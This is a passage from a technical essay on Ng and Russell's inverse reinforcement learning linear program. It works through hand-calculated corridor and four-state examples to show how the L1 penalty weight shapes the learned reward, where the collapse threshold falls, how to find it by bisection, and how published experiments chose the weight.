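F(R) − λ‖R‖₁  ≥  F(S) − λ‖S‖₁
F(S) − μ‖S‖₁  ≥  F(R) − μ‖R‖₁
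```

Adding the two inequalities cancels the total margins and leaves (μ − λ)‖R‖₁ ≥ (μ − λ)‖S‖₁. Since μ − λ is positive, the norm of R is at least the norm of S. Rearranging the first inequality gives F(R) − F(S) ≥ λ(‖R‖₁ − ‖S‖₁). The right-hand side is not negative, so the total margin of R is at least that of S.

The total margin per unit of reward instead rises with λ, going from 2 to 2.5 to 3 in the corridor. By the second inequality, R has at most μ of extra margin for each extra unit of norm compared with S. If S is not zero, its ratio of margin to norm is at least μ, because otherwise it would score below zero. The extra reward in R therefore adds no more margin per unit than S has on average, so R's ratio cannot exceed S's. Raising λ removes the reward that contributes the least margin per unit, until only rewards with the best ratio remain.

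As λ rises, the sum of the reward's absolute values falls or stays the same, but its largest entry does not shrink gradually. In the corridor, R3 stays at 1 for every λ below 3 and then drops to 0. To halve the rewards, a user has to halve R_max, because λ only determines which rewards are worth their penalty.

The monotonicity result also applies only to totals. A larger penalty weight can lower the total margin while raising the margin of the expert's action in one state. When λ passes 1 in the corridor, the margin in state 1 rises from 1 to 1.5, because setting R2 to zero makes the state to its right more attractive. The margin in state 3 falls from 2 to 1.

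The Gradient summarizes the effect of λ in one of Ng and Russell's experiments by writing that the estimated reward becomes simpler as the coefficient increases. In the corridor this is true of the number of nonzero entries, which goes from three to two to one to none. It is not true of the preferences that the reward describes. Amin and Singh's convention of shifting and rescaling each reward to run from 0 to 1 makes the preferences easy to compare:

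| λ | Solution | Shifted and rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | (−1, −1, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| 1 to 2 | (−1, 0, 1) | (0, 0.5, 1) |
| 2 to 3 | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |

Agents with rewards (−1, −1, 1) and (0, 0, 1) both care only about being in state 3. When λ passes 1, the solution changes to a reward that is also higher in state 2 than in state 1. When λ passes 2, it changes to one under which the agent again cares only about state 3. The first jump makes the reward vector sparser but the agent's preferences more complicated, with three levels instead of two.

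### Two experts with the same solution path

The expert's true reward affects the program's output only through the expert policy. Suppose one expert's true reward is (0, 0, 1) and another's is (0, 0.5, 1). The second expert's margins are 0.75, 1.25 and 0.5, all positive, so always moving right is the only optimal policy for the second expert, as it is for the first. The program gets the same input from both experts, so for any given λ, it returns the same solution for both.

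When λ is between 2 and 3, that solution is (0, 0, 1). It is as sparse as a nonzero reward can be, and it matches the first expert's true reward exactly. It is wrong for the second expert because it leaves out the preference for state 2 over state 1. When λ is between 1 and 2, the solution is (−1, 0, 1), which describes the second expert's preferences exactly but is wrong for the first. Both true rewards are on the path, up to scale and baseline, but the expert's behavior contains no information about which λ is right. Preferring the sparser reward means assuming that the expert is more likely to care about a single state.

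The difference has no effect in the corridor, where both rewards lead to the same policy. It can matter elsewhere. Take the rebuilt corridor from the discussion of experimental ambiguity, in which an agent can never leave state 2 or state 3, and make the gamble in state 1 less favorable. It now leads to state 3 one time in four and otherwise leaves the agent in state 1. With γ = 0.5, a learner that starts in state 1 does as follows, measured by the expert's true reward:

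| Expert's true reward | Learner's reward | Learner's choice in state 1 | Value obtained | Best possible value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.5, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | gambles until it reaches state 3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0, 1) | (−1, 0, 1) | enters state 2 | 0 | 0.4 |

The learner with the sparse reward loses a fifth of the available value if the expert also likes state 2, while the learner with the less sparse reward loses all of it if the expert does not like state 2. Mistakenly choosing the sparse reward is therefore safer in this environment, but that depends on the odds of the gamble and the value of state 2, neither of which the program takes into account.

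*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes a criterion for choosing a policy in a new environment when the compatible rewards lead to different policies there. Ng and Russell's objective also determines the choice, but it scores rewards only by their margins and norms in the original environment.

As in the driver example, more observations of the same kind would not help. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) illustrates this with a numerical experiment that generates a random reward for 10 states and 5 actions, computes the optimal policy for a discount factor of 0.95, and then searches for a reward that explains the policy. The learned reward leads to nearly the same policy but differs from the true reward, even though the search uses the complete policy and transition probabilities.

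The paper also runs the search with two optimal policies, computed for two different discount factors. A second discount factor would add nothing in the corridor, because the optimal policy is to move right in every state for every γ between 0 and 1.

Information about how strongly the two experts prefer moving right could distinguish them. Belomestny, Naumov and Samsonov (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, obtain a unique reward by combining entropy regularization with least-squares reconstruction. Under entropy regularization, the expert sometimes takes inferior actions, and does so more often when the margin is smaller. In state 3 the margin is 1 for the first expert and 0.5 for the second, so with a small bonus for randomness the second would step left more often, and an observer could tell them apart by counting those steps. Ng and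 Russell's program cannot use such counts, because its input is a single action for each state.

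## A four-state example where the reward vanishes all at once

In the corridor, the optimality constraints never affected the solution, and the reward's nonzero entries dropped to zero one at a time as λ rose. Neither is true in general. The next example has four states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.5, and all its figures were calculated by hand.

| State | The expert's action leads to | The other action leads to |
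|---|---|---|
| 1 | state 1 | state 2 |
| 2 | state 1 | state 3 |
| 3 | state 3 | state 2 |
| 4 | state 1 | state 3 |

The expert stays in states 1 and 3, and moves to state 1 from states 2 and 4. The expert could get from state 3 to state 1 in two steps, through state 2, but doesn't.

The values of the states under the expert policy are V1 = 2R1, V2 = R1 + R2, V3 = 2R3 and V4 = R1 + R4. The margins follow by subtraction:

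```
state 1:   V1 − V2  =   R1 − R2
state 2:   V1 − V3  =  2R1 − 2R3
state 3:   V3 − V2  =  2R3 − R2 − R1
state 4:   V1 − V3  =  2R1 − 2R3
total:     F(R)     =  4R1 − 2R2 − 2R3
```

The constraints hold exactly when R3 is at most R1 and at least the average of R1 and R2. State 1 has to be at least as good as state 3, or the expert would not choose it from states 2 and 4. But state 3 has to be good enough that the detour through state 2 isn't worth making.

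### The solution at every penalty weight

In the corridor, we could ignore the constraints and maximize each state's part of the objective separately, but that doesn't work here. With a reward bound of 1, it gives (1, −1, −1, 0) when λ is below 2 and (1, 0, 0, 0) when λ is between 2 and 4. An agent with either reward would leave state 3 and head for state 1, so both rewards have a negative margin in state 3 and the constraints exclude them.

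To find the true solution, note that the margin in state 3 is at least zero for every compatible reward. Adding it to the total margin can therefore only raise the total:

F(R) ≤ F(R) + (2R3 − R2 − R1) = 3R1 − 3R2 ≤ 3|R1| + 3|R2|.

Subtracting the penalty from both ends shows that no compatible reward scores more than (3 − λ)(|R1| + |R2|) − λ(|R3| + |R4|). For λ between 0 and 3, this bound has a maximum of 6 − 2λ, reached when |R1| = |R2| = 1 and R3 = R4 = 0. The only compatible reward that achieves this score is (1, −1, 0, 0). For λ above 3, the bound is negative for every nonzero reward, so the solution is the all-zero reward.

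The solution is thus (1, −1, 0, 0) for every λ between 0 and 3, and both nonzero entries disappear at λ = 3. Here is how it compares with some other compatible rewards:

| Reward (R1, R2, R3, R4) | Margins in states 1 to 4 | Total | L1 norm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 0, 0) | 2, 2, 0, 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 − 2λ |
| (1, −1, 0.5, 0) | 2, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 2.5 | 5 − 2.5λ |
| (1, 0, 0.5, 0) | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 − 1.5λ |
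| (0, −1, 0, 0) | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 − λ |

The constraint on state 3 links the two entries. If we set R2 to zero and leave R1 at 1, R3 has to rise to 0.5 to keep the expert in state 3, which gives the third reward in the table. If we set R1 to zero instead, we get the fourth reward. Both have a total margin of 2 per unit of reward, compared with 3 for (1, −1, 0, 0), so neither is ever the solution.

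The entries vanish together because of the constraint, and suddenly because the program is linear, as in the corridor. *CLASSO* (Hobson, Butcher and Lentati, 2026) studies the lasso with linear constraints on its coefficients, and proves that its solution changes continuously with λ when the quadratic part of the objective is strictly curved. Where the data don't supply enough curvature, it adds a small squared penalty, which also changes the problem. If we subtract a quarter of the sum of squared rewards from the four-state objective, the solution is still (1, −1, 0, 0) up to λ = 2.5. From there both entries shrink linearly instead of jumping, and reach zero together at λ = 3, the same threshold as before.

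The example also shows that a penalty weight just below the threshold need not give the sparsest informative reward, although Zhu and colleagues describe their procedure for tuning λ as finding the reward with maximum sparsity. The reward (0, −1, 0, 0) is compatible and has a positive total margin and only one nonzero entry, but the program doesn't return it for any λ. Just below the threshold, the program returns the reward with the most margin per unit, however many nonzero entries it has.

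### The reward of state 4

No action leads to state 4, so R4 appears in none of the margins. Every reward (1, −1, 0, t) with t between −1 and 1 is therefore optimal when λ is 0, but t must be 0 for any positive λ.

That zero is a default, and the expert's behavior gives no evidence for it. It gives state 4 the same reward as state 3, halfway between the best state and the worst. If someone used the learned reward in a new environment where state 4 could be reached, the learner would act on that ranking.

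State 4 also adds a degenerate reward that the corridor does not have. Under (0, 0, 0, 1), all four margins are zero and every policy is optimal, even though the reward isn't constant.

State 4 affects the result even though its reward does not, because the program includes its margin in the total. If we delete state 4, the total margin becomes 2R1 − 2R2 and the collapse threshold drops from 3 to 2. The expert's behavior in the remaining states does not change, and an agent that starts in one of them can never reach state 4. With a penalty weight of 2.5, the program returns (1, −1, 0, 0) if the model includes state 4 and the all-zero reward if it does not.

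### A tie that no penalty weight removes

The solution (1, −1, 0, 0) has a margin of zero in state 3. An agent that stays there receives no reward. If it leaves, it receives −1 in state 2 and then 1 at every step in state 1, for a value of −1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0 on arrival in state 2. Staying and leaving are equally good, so the learned reward does not determine what to do in state 3, even though the expert's choice there is known.

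Some compatible rewards have no tie. For example, (1, −1, 0.5, 0) makes the expert's action strictly better in every state, but it scores lower than the solution at every λ. Raising R3 by 0.5 adds 1 to the margin in state 3 and subtracts 1 from the margin in each of states 2 and 4, so the total margin falls by 1 before the penalty is counted.

The margin term therefore causes the tie. The tie is present at λ = 0 and remains until λ reaches 3, above which every state has a tie. No λ gives a reward that makes the expert policy uniquely optimal, but a program that requires a minimum margin in each state would.

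How much a learner loses by breaking the tie in favor of leaving state 3 depends on the expert's true reward. If that reward is (1, −1, 0.5, 0), staying is worth 1, and a learner that leaves gets 0.5. If it is (1, −5, 0.5, 0), the expert policy is still optimal and the program returns the same reward as before. Staying is still worth 1, but the learner that leaves gets −1.5.

### A formula for the threshold

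Zhu and colleagues give a formula for a penalty weight at which the all-zero reward becomes optimal. The formula uses the subdifferential, which extends slope to convex functions with corners. Soong, Guan and Ahmad (2024), in *Convex Analysis II*, define a subgradient of f at a point x as a vector g for which f(y) ≥ f(x) + g·(y − x) at every y. Geometrically, a flat surface with slope g that touches the graph of f at x never rises above the graph. The subdifferential at x is the set of all such vectors. For the absolute value function at zero, this set is the interval from −1 to 1, and for the L1 norm at the all-zero reward, it is all vectors whose entries lie between −1 and 1.

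Zhu and colleagues minimize −F(R) + λ‖R‖₁, which is Ng and Russell's objective with the sign reversed. In the notation used here, their formula is

λ_max = the smallest ‖z‖∞ over all z in the subdifferential of −F at R = 0,

where ‖z‖∞, the maximum norm, is the largest absolute value among the entries of z. Their argument has four steps:

1. The all-zero reward satisfies all the constraints, so it is a candidate solution.
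2. It minimizes the objective if the zero vector is one of the objective's subgradients there, because the flat surface under the function is then level and no reward can score better.
3. Subgradients of a sum are sums of subgradients. The condition therefore asks for some z in the subdifferential of −F and some vector s with entries between −1 and 1 such that z + λs = 0.
4. Such an s exists exactly when every entry of z has an absolute value of at most λ. Some z meets this requirement once λ reaches the smallest maximum norm in the subdifferential.

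Each state in the four-state example has only one alternative action, so −F is the linear function −4R1 + 2R2 + 2R3. Boyd notes in lecture slides on subgradients that the gradient is the only subgradient wherever a function is differentiable. Here the gradient is (−4, 2, 2, 0). Its maximum norm is 4, so the formula gives 4, but the reward is already zero once λ passes 3.

Zhu and colleagues correctly prove that the all-zero reward is optimal for every λ of at least 4, but they are wrong to treat 4 as the critical value. They use the constraints only in the first step of their argument, to check that the all-zero reward is allowed. From the second step on, they compare it with every other reward, including those that would make the expert's policy suboptimal. At λ = 3.5, for example, their condition fails because (1, 0, 0, 0) scores 0.5 and the all-zero reward scores zero. But the program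 excludes (1, 0, 0, 0), and no allowed reward scores above zero, so the all-zero reward is still optimal.

The formula gives the largest ratio of total margin to norm over all rewards, whether or not they satisfy the constraints. It can therefore overestimate the threshold but never underestimate it. It is exact whenever a reward that attains this maximum also satisfies the constraints, as (0, 0, 1) does in the corridor.

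### Adding the constraints

For a constrained problem, the optimality condition needs a multiplier for each constraint, a nonnegative number by which the constraint's slope enters the sum. Boyd gives this version in slides from another Stanford course, with a multiplier of zero for every constraint that is not tight. The bounds |R_i| ≤ R_max are not tight at the all-zero reward, so they drop out. The optimality constraints are all tight there and have to stay in. The corrected formula is

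```
λ₀  =  min  ‖ −z + sum over a ≠ a1 of  D_aᵀ μ_a ‖∞

       over all z in the subdifferential of −F at R = 0
       and all vectors μ_a with no negative entries
```

where D_aᵀ is the transpose of D_a and μ_a holds one multiplier per state. Setting every multiplier to zero recovers the 2025 formula.

Boyd's version assumes that some point satisfies every inequality strictly. This assumption can fail here because an alternative action with the same effect as the expert's has a gap of zero under every reward. Slides published by MIT OpenCourseWare show that it is unnecessary when the objective is piecewise linear and the constraints are linear, as they are in Ng and Russell's program.

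In the four-state example, −z is (4, −2, −2, 0), the coefficients of the total margin. The constraint on state 3 has coefficients (−1, −1, 2, 0). With a multiplier of 1 on that constraint and 0 on the rest, the sum is

(4, −2, −2, 0) + (−1, −1, 2, 0) = (3, −3, 0, 0),

whose maximum norm is 3. This vector is a certificate that the threshold is at most 3, because it says that F(R) ≤ 3R1 − 3R2 ≤ 3‖R‖₁ for every compatible reward, which is the inequality that solved the example. The reward (1, −1, 0, 0), with a total margin of 6 and a norm of 2, shows that the threshold is at least 3. Anyone can check both by hand without trusting a solver.

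A different multiplier m on state 3 would give (4 − m, −2 − m, 2m − 2, 0). If m is below 1, the first entry is larger than 3, and if m is above 1, the second is larger than 3 in absolute value. At m = 1 both have absolute value 3, which is another way to see why R1 and R2 vanish together. Schmelzer and Hastie (2026), in *The Critical Line Algorithm and the Constrained LASSO*, describe how an L1 penalty holds a variable at zero while its multiplier stays between −λ and λ. As λ falls from above 3, the ends of that interval reach 3 and −3 at the same moment, and both rewards are released from zero.

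With more than two actions, the minimum in each margin gives −F corners, and its subdifferential at zero contains more than one vector. All the action gaps are zero under the all-zero reward, so every alternative action ties for the minimum. By Boyd's rule for the maximum of several functions, we get every z by choosing nonnegative weights on the alternative actions in each state that add up to 1, and averaging their rows of D_a (with the sign reversed). The multipliers can only add to these weights, so the correction amounts to a small change:

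```
λ₀  =  min  ‖ sum over states i and actions a ≠ a1 of  w_ia D_a(i) ‖∞

       over all w_ia ≥ 0 whose sum over a is at least 1 in every state i
```

The 2025 formula is the same except that the weights in each state must sum to exactly 1. In the four-state example, that formula counts each state's margin once, while the correct minimum counts the margin in state 3 twice. Both versions are linear programs, so the correct one is no harder to compute.

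Statisticians face the same problem with the constrained lasso, whose path-following algorithms start from the largest penalty weight at which the solution changes. *Algorithms for Fitting the Constrained Lasso* (2016) calculates that weight using multipliers from a linear program that minimizes the L1 norm subject to the constraints. It warns that this approach can fail when the linear program has several solutions. Adapted to the four-state example, the linear program has only one solution, the all-zero reward, but many valid sets of multipliers. One valid set has every multiplier equal to zero, which again gives a starting weight of 4. Hobson and colleagues avoid this by choosing the multipliers that minimize the starting weight, which gives 3 here.

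### Setting λ equal to the formula's value

Zhu and colleagues write that a user can find the "simplest" reward by calculating λ_max and setting λ to that value. *Reinforcement Learning Journal Club* (2025), a set of slides on their paper, repeats this advice directly below the statement that the all-zero reward is optimal whenever λ is at least λ_max.

The advice fails even when the formula is exact, because the all-zero reward is one of the tied solutions at the threshold. In the four-state example at λ = 3, the solutions are the rewards (c, −c, 0, 0) with c from 0 to 1, and a solver may return any of them.

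In this example the formula gives λ = 4, but the true threshold is 3. At λ = 4 the all-zero reward is the only solution, rather than one of several tied solutions. A user who reduced the formula's value by 10 percent, to 3.6, would still get a reward of zero in every state. A bisection search would converge to 3 because it solves the program itself, including the optimality constraints, and it could use 4 as its upper end.

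## Choosing the weight in published experiments and code

Ng and Russell first tried their program on a 5-by-5 grid in which only one square carries a reward. Shaz-5 describes the setup in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, a code repository that repeats their experiments. The agent starts in the lower-left square and heads for the upper-right one, where it stays once it arrives. It can move in the four compass directions, but 30% of the time it moves in a random direction instead.

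The Gradient notes that the estimated reward gets simpler as λ rises. Without a penalty, the estimate can be positive or negative on squares where the true reward is zero, as in the corridor.

Ng and Russell advise setting λ just below the collapse threshold λ₀, and Vaidyanath repeats this advice. It suits this grid because the true reward is nonzero in only one square, and a rule that favors sparse rewards will tend to look good when the experimenter has chosen a sparse reward to recover. Shaz-5 reports a recovered reward close to the true one, but the description of the experiment omits the penalty weight.

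### Searching for the threshold by bisection

Following the advice requires knowing λ₀. Zhu and colleagues write that in practice it is more common to search for it than to calculate it from a formula, and they suggest bisection. Since the optimal value is positive only below λ₀, solving the program once shows which side of the threshold a weight is on:

```
given:  low and high, two weights on either side of the threshold
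        ε, the interval width at which to stop

solve the program with λ = low and keep the reward

repeat until high − low ≤ ε:
    mid = (low + high) / 2
    solve the program with λ = mid
    if the optimal value is zero:   high = mid
    otherwise:                      low = mid, and keep the new reward

return low and the last reward kept
```

Here are the first five steps in the corridor, starting from the interval 0 to 10:

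| λ tried | Optimal value | Solution | New interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 to 5 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | (0, 0, 1) | 2.5 to 5 |
| 3.75 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 2.5 to 3.75 |
| 3.125 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 2.5 to 3.125 |
| 2.8125 | 0.1875 | (0, 0, 1) | 2.8125 to 3.125 |

Each step halves the interval, so ten steps narrow it to less than 0.01. The second step finds the reward that the search returns, and the later steps only locate the threshold more precisely. Dinkelbach's method reaches exactly 3 after solving the corridor four times, but bisection is easier to program.

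Zhu and colleagues' published code for this search declares λ as a CVXPY parameter, which saves computing time when the program is solved repeatedly. The code treats the reward as zero if the optimal value is within 10⁻⁶ of zero. For λ just below the threshold λ₀, the optimal value is (λ₀ − λ) times the norm of the solution, so with a reward bound of 100, the test's error in λ₀ is at most 10⁻⁸.

The test depends on the bound R_max, however. With a bound of one ten-millionth, the corridor's optimal value is below one millionth at every λ, so the code would treat every solution as zero. With a very large bound, the solver's own error could exceed one millionth, and the code could then treat an all-zero reward as nonzero. The advice to pick any positive R_max is therefore not quite right for this code, although it is right for the linear program.

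The code also appears to run forever if the lower end of the interval is already above the threshold. It checks the interval's width only after finding a nonzero optimal value, so it never stops on an all-zero reward. On the corridor with a starting interval of 4 to 10, it tries 7, 5.5, 4.75 and so on toward 4, gets zero every time and never reaches the line that ends the loop. The same happens from any starting interval if λ₀ is zero.

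An upper end that is too low causes an error that is harder to notice. If the code starts on the interval from 0 to 1.5, it stops normally and returns a weight just below 1.5, although the threshold is 3. Solving the program at both ends before starting would catch both mistakes.

The search code also requires every reward to be at least zero, while the main program in the same paper allows rewards down to −R_max. This restriction leaves the threshold at 3 in the corridor but lowers it from 3 to 2 in the four-state example. In the four-state example, R3 must be at least the average of R1 and R2, so when no reward is negative, R3 makes up at least a third of R1 + R2 + R3. The total margin 4R1 − 2R2 − 2R3 is then at most 4 × 2/3 − 2 × 1/3 = 2 per unit of norm.

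The search code therefore returns a weight λ just below 2 with the reward (1, 0, 0.5, 0). With that weight, the main program's solution is (1, −1, 0, 0), and λ is well below the main program's threshold.

The difference can be much larger when avoiding one state best explains the expert's behavior. The main program can give that state a reward of −1 and every other state zero. If rewards must be nonnegative, expressing the same preferences requires a reward of 1 in every other state. On a grid with 256 states, this multiplies the penalty by 255 without changing any margin.

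### A 16-by-16 grid with a weight of 2

Zhu and colleagues set λ to 2 and R_max to 100 on the 16-by-16 grid they used to time the main program. They do not explain how they chose 2 or report results for other weights. The agent can move in four directions or stay, and 10 percent of the time it takes one of these five actions at random. The description of the grid gives no discount factor, so a reader cannot work out from it how close 2 is to the threshold. In a second experiment, on a 48-by-48 grid, they set λ to 0.5, also without explanation.

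An optimal policy for the recovered reward matched the expert's action in 94% of states, and the recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true reward.

The missing 6% is about 15 states. The optimality constraints make the expert's action optimal in every state under the recovered reward, so apart from rounding errors, a mismatch can occur only where another action ties with it. The recovered reward is degenerate in those states. This is harmless where the true reward has the same tie, but otherwise a learner may lose value, and the paper does not report the value of the learned policy. A sweep over λ would show whether a different weight removes the ties, although no weight does so in the four-state example.

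Cosine similarity is harder to interpret. It is the dot product of two reward vectors divided by the product of their lengths, and it equals 1 for rewards that differ only by a positive scale factor. But adding a constant to every entry of a reward changes it. In the corridor, (0, 0, 1) has a similarity of 0.58 with (−1, −1, 1), which describes the same preferences, and a higher similarity of 0.71 with (0, 1, 1), which leaves a tie in state 3.

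Zhu and colleagues write that a random reward would have a similarity of around 0 with the true one. That holds for random rewards centered on zero, but two unrelated rewards with entries spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a similarity of about 0.75. They rescale both rewards to that range for their figure and do not say whether the similarity of 0.85 refers to the rescaled versions. The match in actions is therefore better evidence that the method worked.

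### Tuning the weight for partially observed problems

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments* (Choi and Kim, 2011) extends Ng and Russell's linear program to agents that receive only noisy observations of their state and maintain a belief, a probability for each state. The expert's policy is a graph in which each node prescribes an action and each observation leads to a next node. The constraints require this policy to do at least as well as a set of alternatives at every belief the expert reaches. The objective has the same form as before, but the reward may depend on the action as well as the state.

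Choi and Kim generate the alternatives in three ways and report that all three gave the same reward "with a suitable value for λ". They do not give the value or a procedure for finding it. They add in a footnote that numerical errors in the optimization often affected whether the expert's policy was optimal under their solutions.

Choi and Kim sum the margins over all alternative actions, whereas Ng and Russell count only the margin over the best alternative. Choi and Kim found that summing worked better, and explain that the original version may fail when there are several optimal policies. Summing also changes the scale of λ, so a value that suits their program may not suit Ng and Russell's. For example, if the corridor's agent has a second, identical action for moving left, the margin over the best alternative stays the same in every state, but the sum over all alternatives doubles and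 the collapse threshold rises from 3 to 6.

Choi and Kim's three methods also use different numbers of alternatives. In the Tiger problem, where the agent listens at two doors before opening one, the second method generates 75 alternatives and the third generates 39, so a given λ is likely to weigh more heavily in the third.

They tested the methods on five problems, comparing the expert with a policy that is optimal for the learned reward. The learned policy earned as much true reward as the expert in Tiger, a one-dimensional maze, a 5-by-5 grid and a navigation problem called Heaven/Hell. In Rock Sample, where a rover has to decide which rocks are worth collecting, it fell 13.42 short of the expert's 21.11.

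The two policies in Rock Sample were equally good under the learned reward. The constraints had made the expert's policy optimal, but another optimal policy was much worse under the true reward. The loss thus comes from a tie like the one in the four-state example at every λ below its threshold. Choi and Kim suggest that the objective may be badly suited to picking the right reward from the compatible ones. They report no results for other weights, so it is unclear whether a different λ would have helped.

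In another set of experiments, the learner sees 2,000 recorded runs instead of the expert's full policy. The reward is a weighted sum of given functions, called basis functions, each of which covers some combinations of states and actions. One method maximizes margins in value and keeps the L1 penalty. It also keeps a factor of 2 by which Ng and Russell penalize rewards that make the expert look worse than an alternative, a number they chose heuristically. The other two methods have no L1 penalty, and compare how often the expert and the learner encounter each basis function. The table gives the value of the learned policy under the true reward in the three problems where the methods differed:

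| Problem | Basis functions | Expert | Margins with L1 penalty | Matching by quadratic program | Matching by projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 6 | 1.93 | 1.79 | 1.93 | 1.93 |
| Heaven/Hell | 5 | 8.64 | 8.49 | 8.64 | 8.64 |
| Heaven/Hell | 20 | 8.64 | 5.70 | 8.64 | 8.64 |
| Heaven/Hell | 80 | 8.64 | 8.47 | 8.64 | 8.64 |
| Rock Sample | 11 | 21.11 | 20.84 | 20.05 | 20.38 |
| Rock Sample | 17 | 21.11 | 20.83 | 20.62 | 20.16 |
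| Rock Sample | 1,024 | 21.11 | −26.42 | 17.83 | 19.05 |

With 1,024 basis functions, where about a dozen would have been enough, the method with the L1 penalty did far worse than the others. An L1 penalty should be most useful in such a case, because it can set the weights of redundant functions to zero. The penalty weight may not be the cause. Choi and Kim point out that a reward very different from the true one can produce nearly the same values, so matching values is less reliable than matching the counts directly. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on the penalty to find the few functions that matter.

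### Why a weight does not carry over

The three-state corridor's threshold, 2 + 2γ, rises with the discount factor, and the number of states matters as well. In a corridor with N states whose expert always moves right, almost all the terms in the total margin cancel, leaving twice the difference in value between the two ends:

F(R) = 2(V_N − V_1).

The reward with the most margin per unit is a single reward in the last state, so the collapse threshold is

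λ₀ = 2(1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(N−2)).

| States | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3.8 | 3.98 |
| 10 | 3.99 | 12.3 | 17.3 |
| 100 | 4 | 20 | 126 |

With γ = 0.5, a longer corridor hardly changes the threshold, because a distant reward adds almost nothing to the margins. With γ = 0.99, a weight of 5 gives a zero reward in a three-state corridor but is far below the threshold in a 100-state one. Xu and colleagues argue that the planning horizon, which the discount factor controls in this program, is critical to recovering the reward accurately. A user who adjusts γ for that reason has to find λ₀ again.

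The reward bound does not affect the threshold, so differences in the bound between published experiments do not make their weights harder to compare.

An example script by Matthew Alger (2015), in an open-source collection of inverse reinforcement learning algorithms, shows what can go wrong. It runs the linear program on a 5-by-5 grid with a 30% chance of random movement and a discount factor of 0.2. The last two arguments it passes to the solver are 1 and 5, presumably the reward bound and the penalty weight. If the weight is 5, it is too large for Ng and Russell's program on this grid. A hand calculation shows why, assuming that the rewarded square is the upper-right corner and the expert moves only up or right:

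1. The random part of the movement is the same for every action, so it cancels from the margins. Each margin is at most 0.7 times the value of the square the expert aims for, minus 0.7 times the value of the square to the left.
2. The expert aims for any given square from at most three squares, counting the corner itself, where the expert runs into the wall. The total margin is therefore at most 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 times the sum of the absolute values of V.
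3. The probabilities of entering a given square, added up over all the squares the agent could come from, total at most 2.1 + 0.3 = 2.4. Since V = R + γP_a1V, the sum of the absolute values of V is at most ‖R‖₁/(1 − 0.2 × 2.4), or about 1.92‖R‖₁.
4. Multiplying the two bounds gives F(R) ≤ 4.04‖R‖₁, so λ₀ is at most 4.04.

At a weight of 5, the program's only solution is then a reward of zero in every square. The script plots the reward on a color scale that adjusts to the data, so a user who doesn't read the numbers on the color bar could easily mistake rounding errors of a billionth for a map of the expert's preferences. If the weight is 1 and the bound is 5, this calculation does not rule out a useful reward.

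Reporting λ as a fraction of λ₀ would make published weights easier to compare. The fraction does not change if someone drops γ from the margins or lists the same action twice under Choi and Kim's objective. But the same fraction can give different solutions in different problems. At 40% of λ₀, the three-state corridor's solution is (−1, 0, 1) when γ is 0.5 and (−1, −1, 1) when γ is 0.9.

### Sparseness or prediction

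The observed behavior doesn't determine which weight below λ₀ to use, and the advice to go just below λ₀ is based on a preference for simplicity. This preference has some merit, because a reward on a few states is easier to inspect and the expert's behavior may not support additional nonzero entries.

Choi and Kim's results on Tiger show that a preference for sparse rewards can change the learned reward without changing the agent's behavior. The true reward is −1 for listening, 10 for opening the correct door and −100 for opening the wrong one. The learned reward for listening is zero, which Choi and Kim attribute to their preference for sparse rewards. The agent still behaves like the expert because discounting already gives it a reason not to wait. In an environment with a different delay or discount factor, replacing the −1 with zero could change its behavior.

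In Heaven/Hell, the true reward is 1 for reaching heaven and −1 for reaching hell. The learned reward instead gives the agent 1 for moving in the expert's direction at each point on the route. This reward reproduces the expert's policy, but it would be little help to an agent that had to reach heaven by another route.

In supervised learning, people commonly choose the weight of an L1 penalty by testing how well the fitted model predicts held-out data. The nearest equivalent of Ng and Russell's advice would be to lower the weight only until the first coefficients become nonzero, however badly the model predicts. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Choi and Kim compare these two ways of choosing λ, and both evaluate their rewards in the environment they used for fitting.

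We can make such a comparison by hand in the three-state corridor with γ = 0.5. We leave one state's margin out of the objective and its inequality out of the constraints, solve the program, and check whether the solution makes the expert's action strictly better than the alternative in that state. The omitted state isn't fully held out, because calculating V still requires knowing what the expert does there on later visits.

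| State left out | Solution as λ rises | Reward becomes zero at | Weights that predict the expert's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−1, −1, 1), then (0, −1, 1) from 1, then (0, 0, 1) from 1.5 | 2.5 | below 1, and 1.5 to 2.5 |
| 2 | (−1, −1, 1), then (−1, 0, 1) from 0.5, then (0, 0, 1) from 1 | 1.5 | all below 1.5 |
| 3 | (−1, 0, 1) | 2 | all positive weights below 2 |

A positive weight below 1 gives correct predictions of the expert's action in all three states, and no weight above 1 does. Choosing λ for predictive accuracy would therefore put it below 1, while Ng and Russell's advice puts it just below 3. The full program's solutions at those weights are (−1, −1, 1) and (0, 0, 1), which describe the same preferences, so the disagreement is harmless here.

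The outcome also depends on how we adjust λ between runs. Leaving out a state removes a margin from the total, so each run has a lower threshold than the full program. If we set λ to the same fraction of each run's threshold, the rewards found with λ just below the threshold also predict all three actions correctly. Only fractions between 0.4 and 0.6 fail to do so, because the solution without state 1 is then (0, −1, 1), which makes moving left and moving right equally good in state 1.

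## Contradictory experts and partial observations

Setting λ below the collapse threshold λ₀ works only if the threshold is above zero. Suppose the corridor's expert sometimes moves right and sometimes left, and we require both actions to be optimal in every state. In state 1, moving right leads to state 2 and moving left leads back to state 1, so both can be optimal only if V1 = V2. Likewise, both can be optimal in state 3 only if V2 = V3. All three states then have the same value, which happens only when the reward is constant.

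Constant rewards have zero margin, so λ₀ = 0 and the all-zero reward is the only solution for every positive λ. Setting λ to 0 only makes the other constant rewards optimal too.

### How much contradiction it takes

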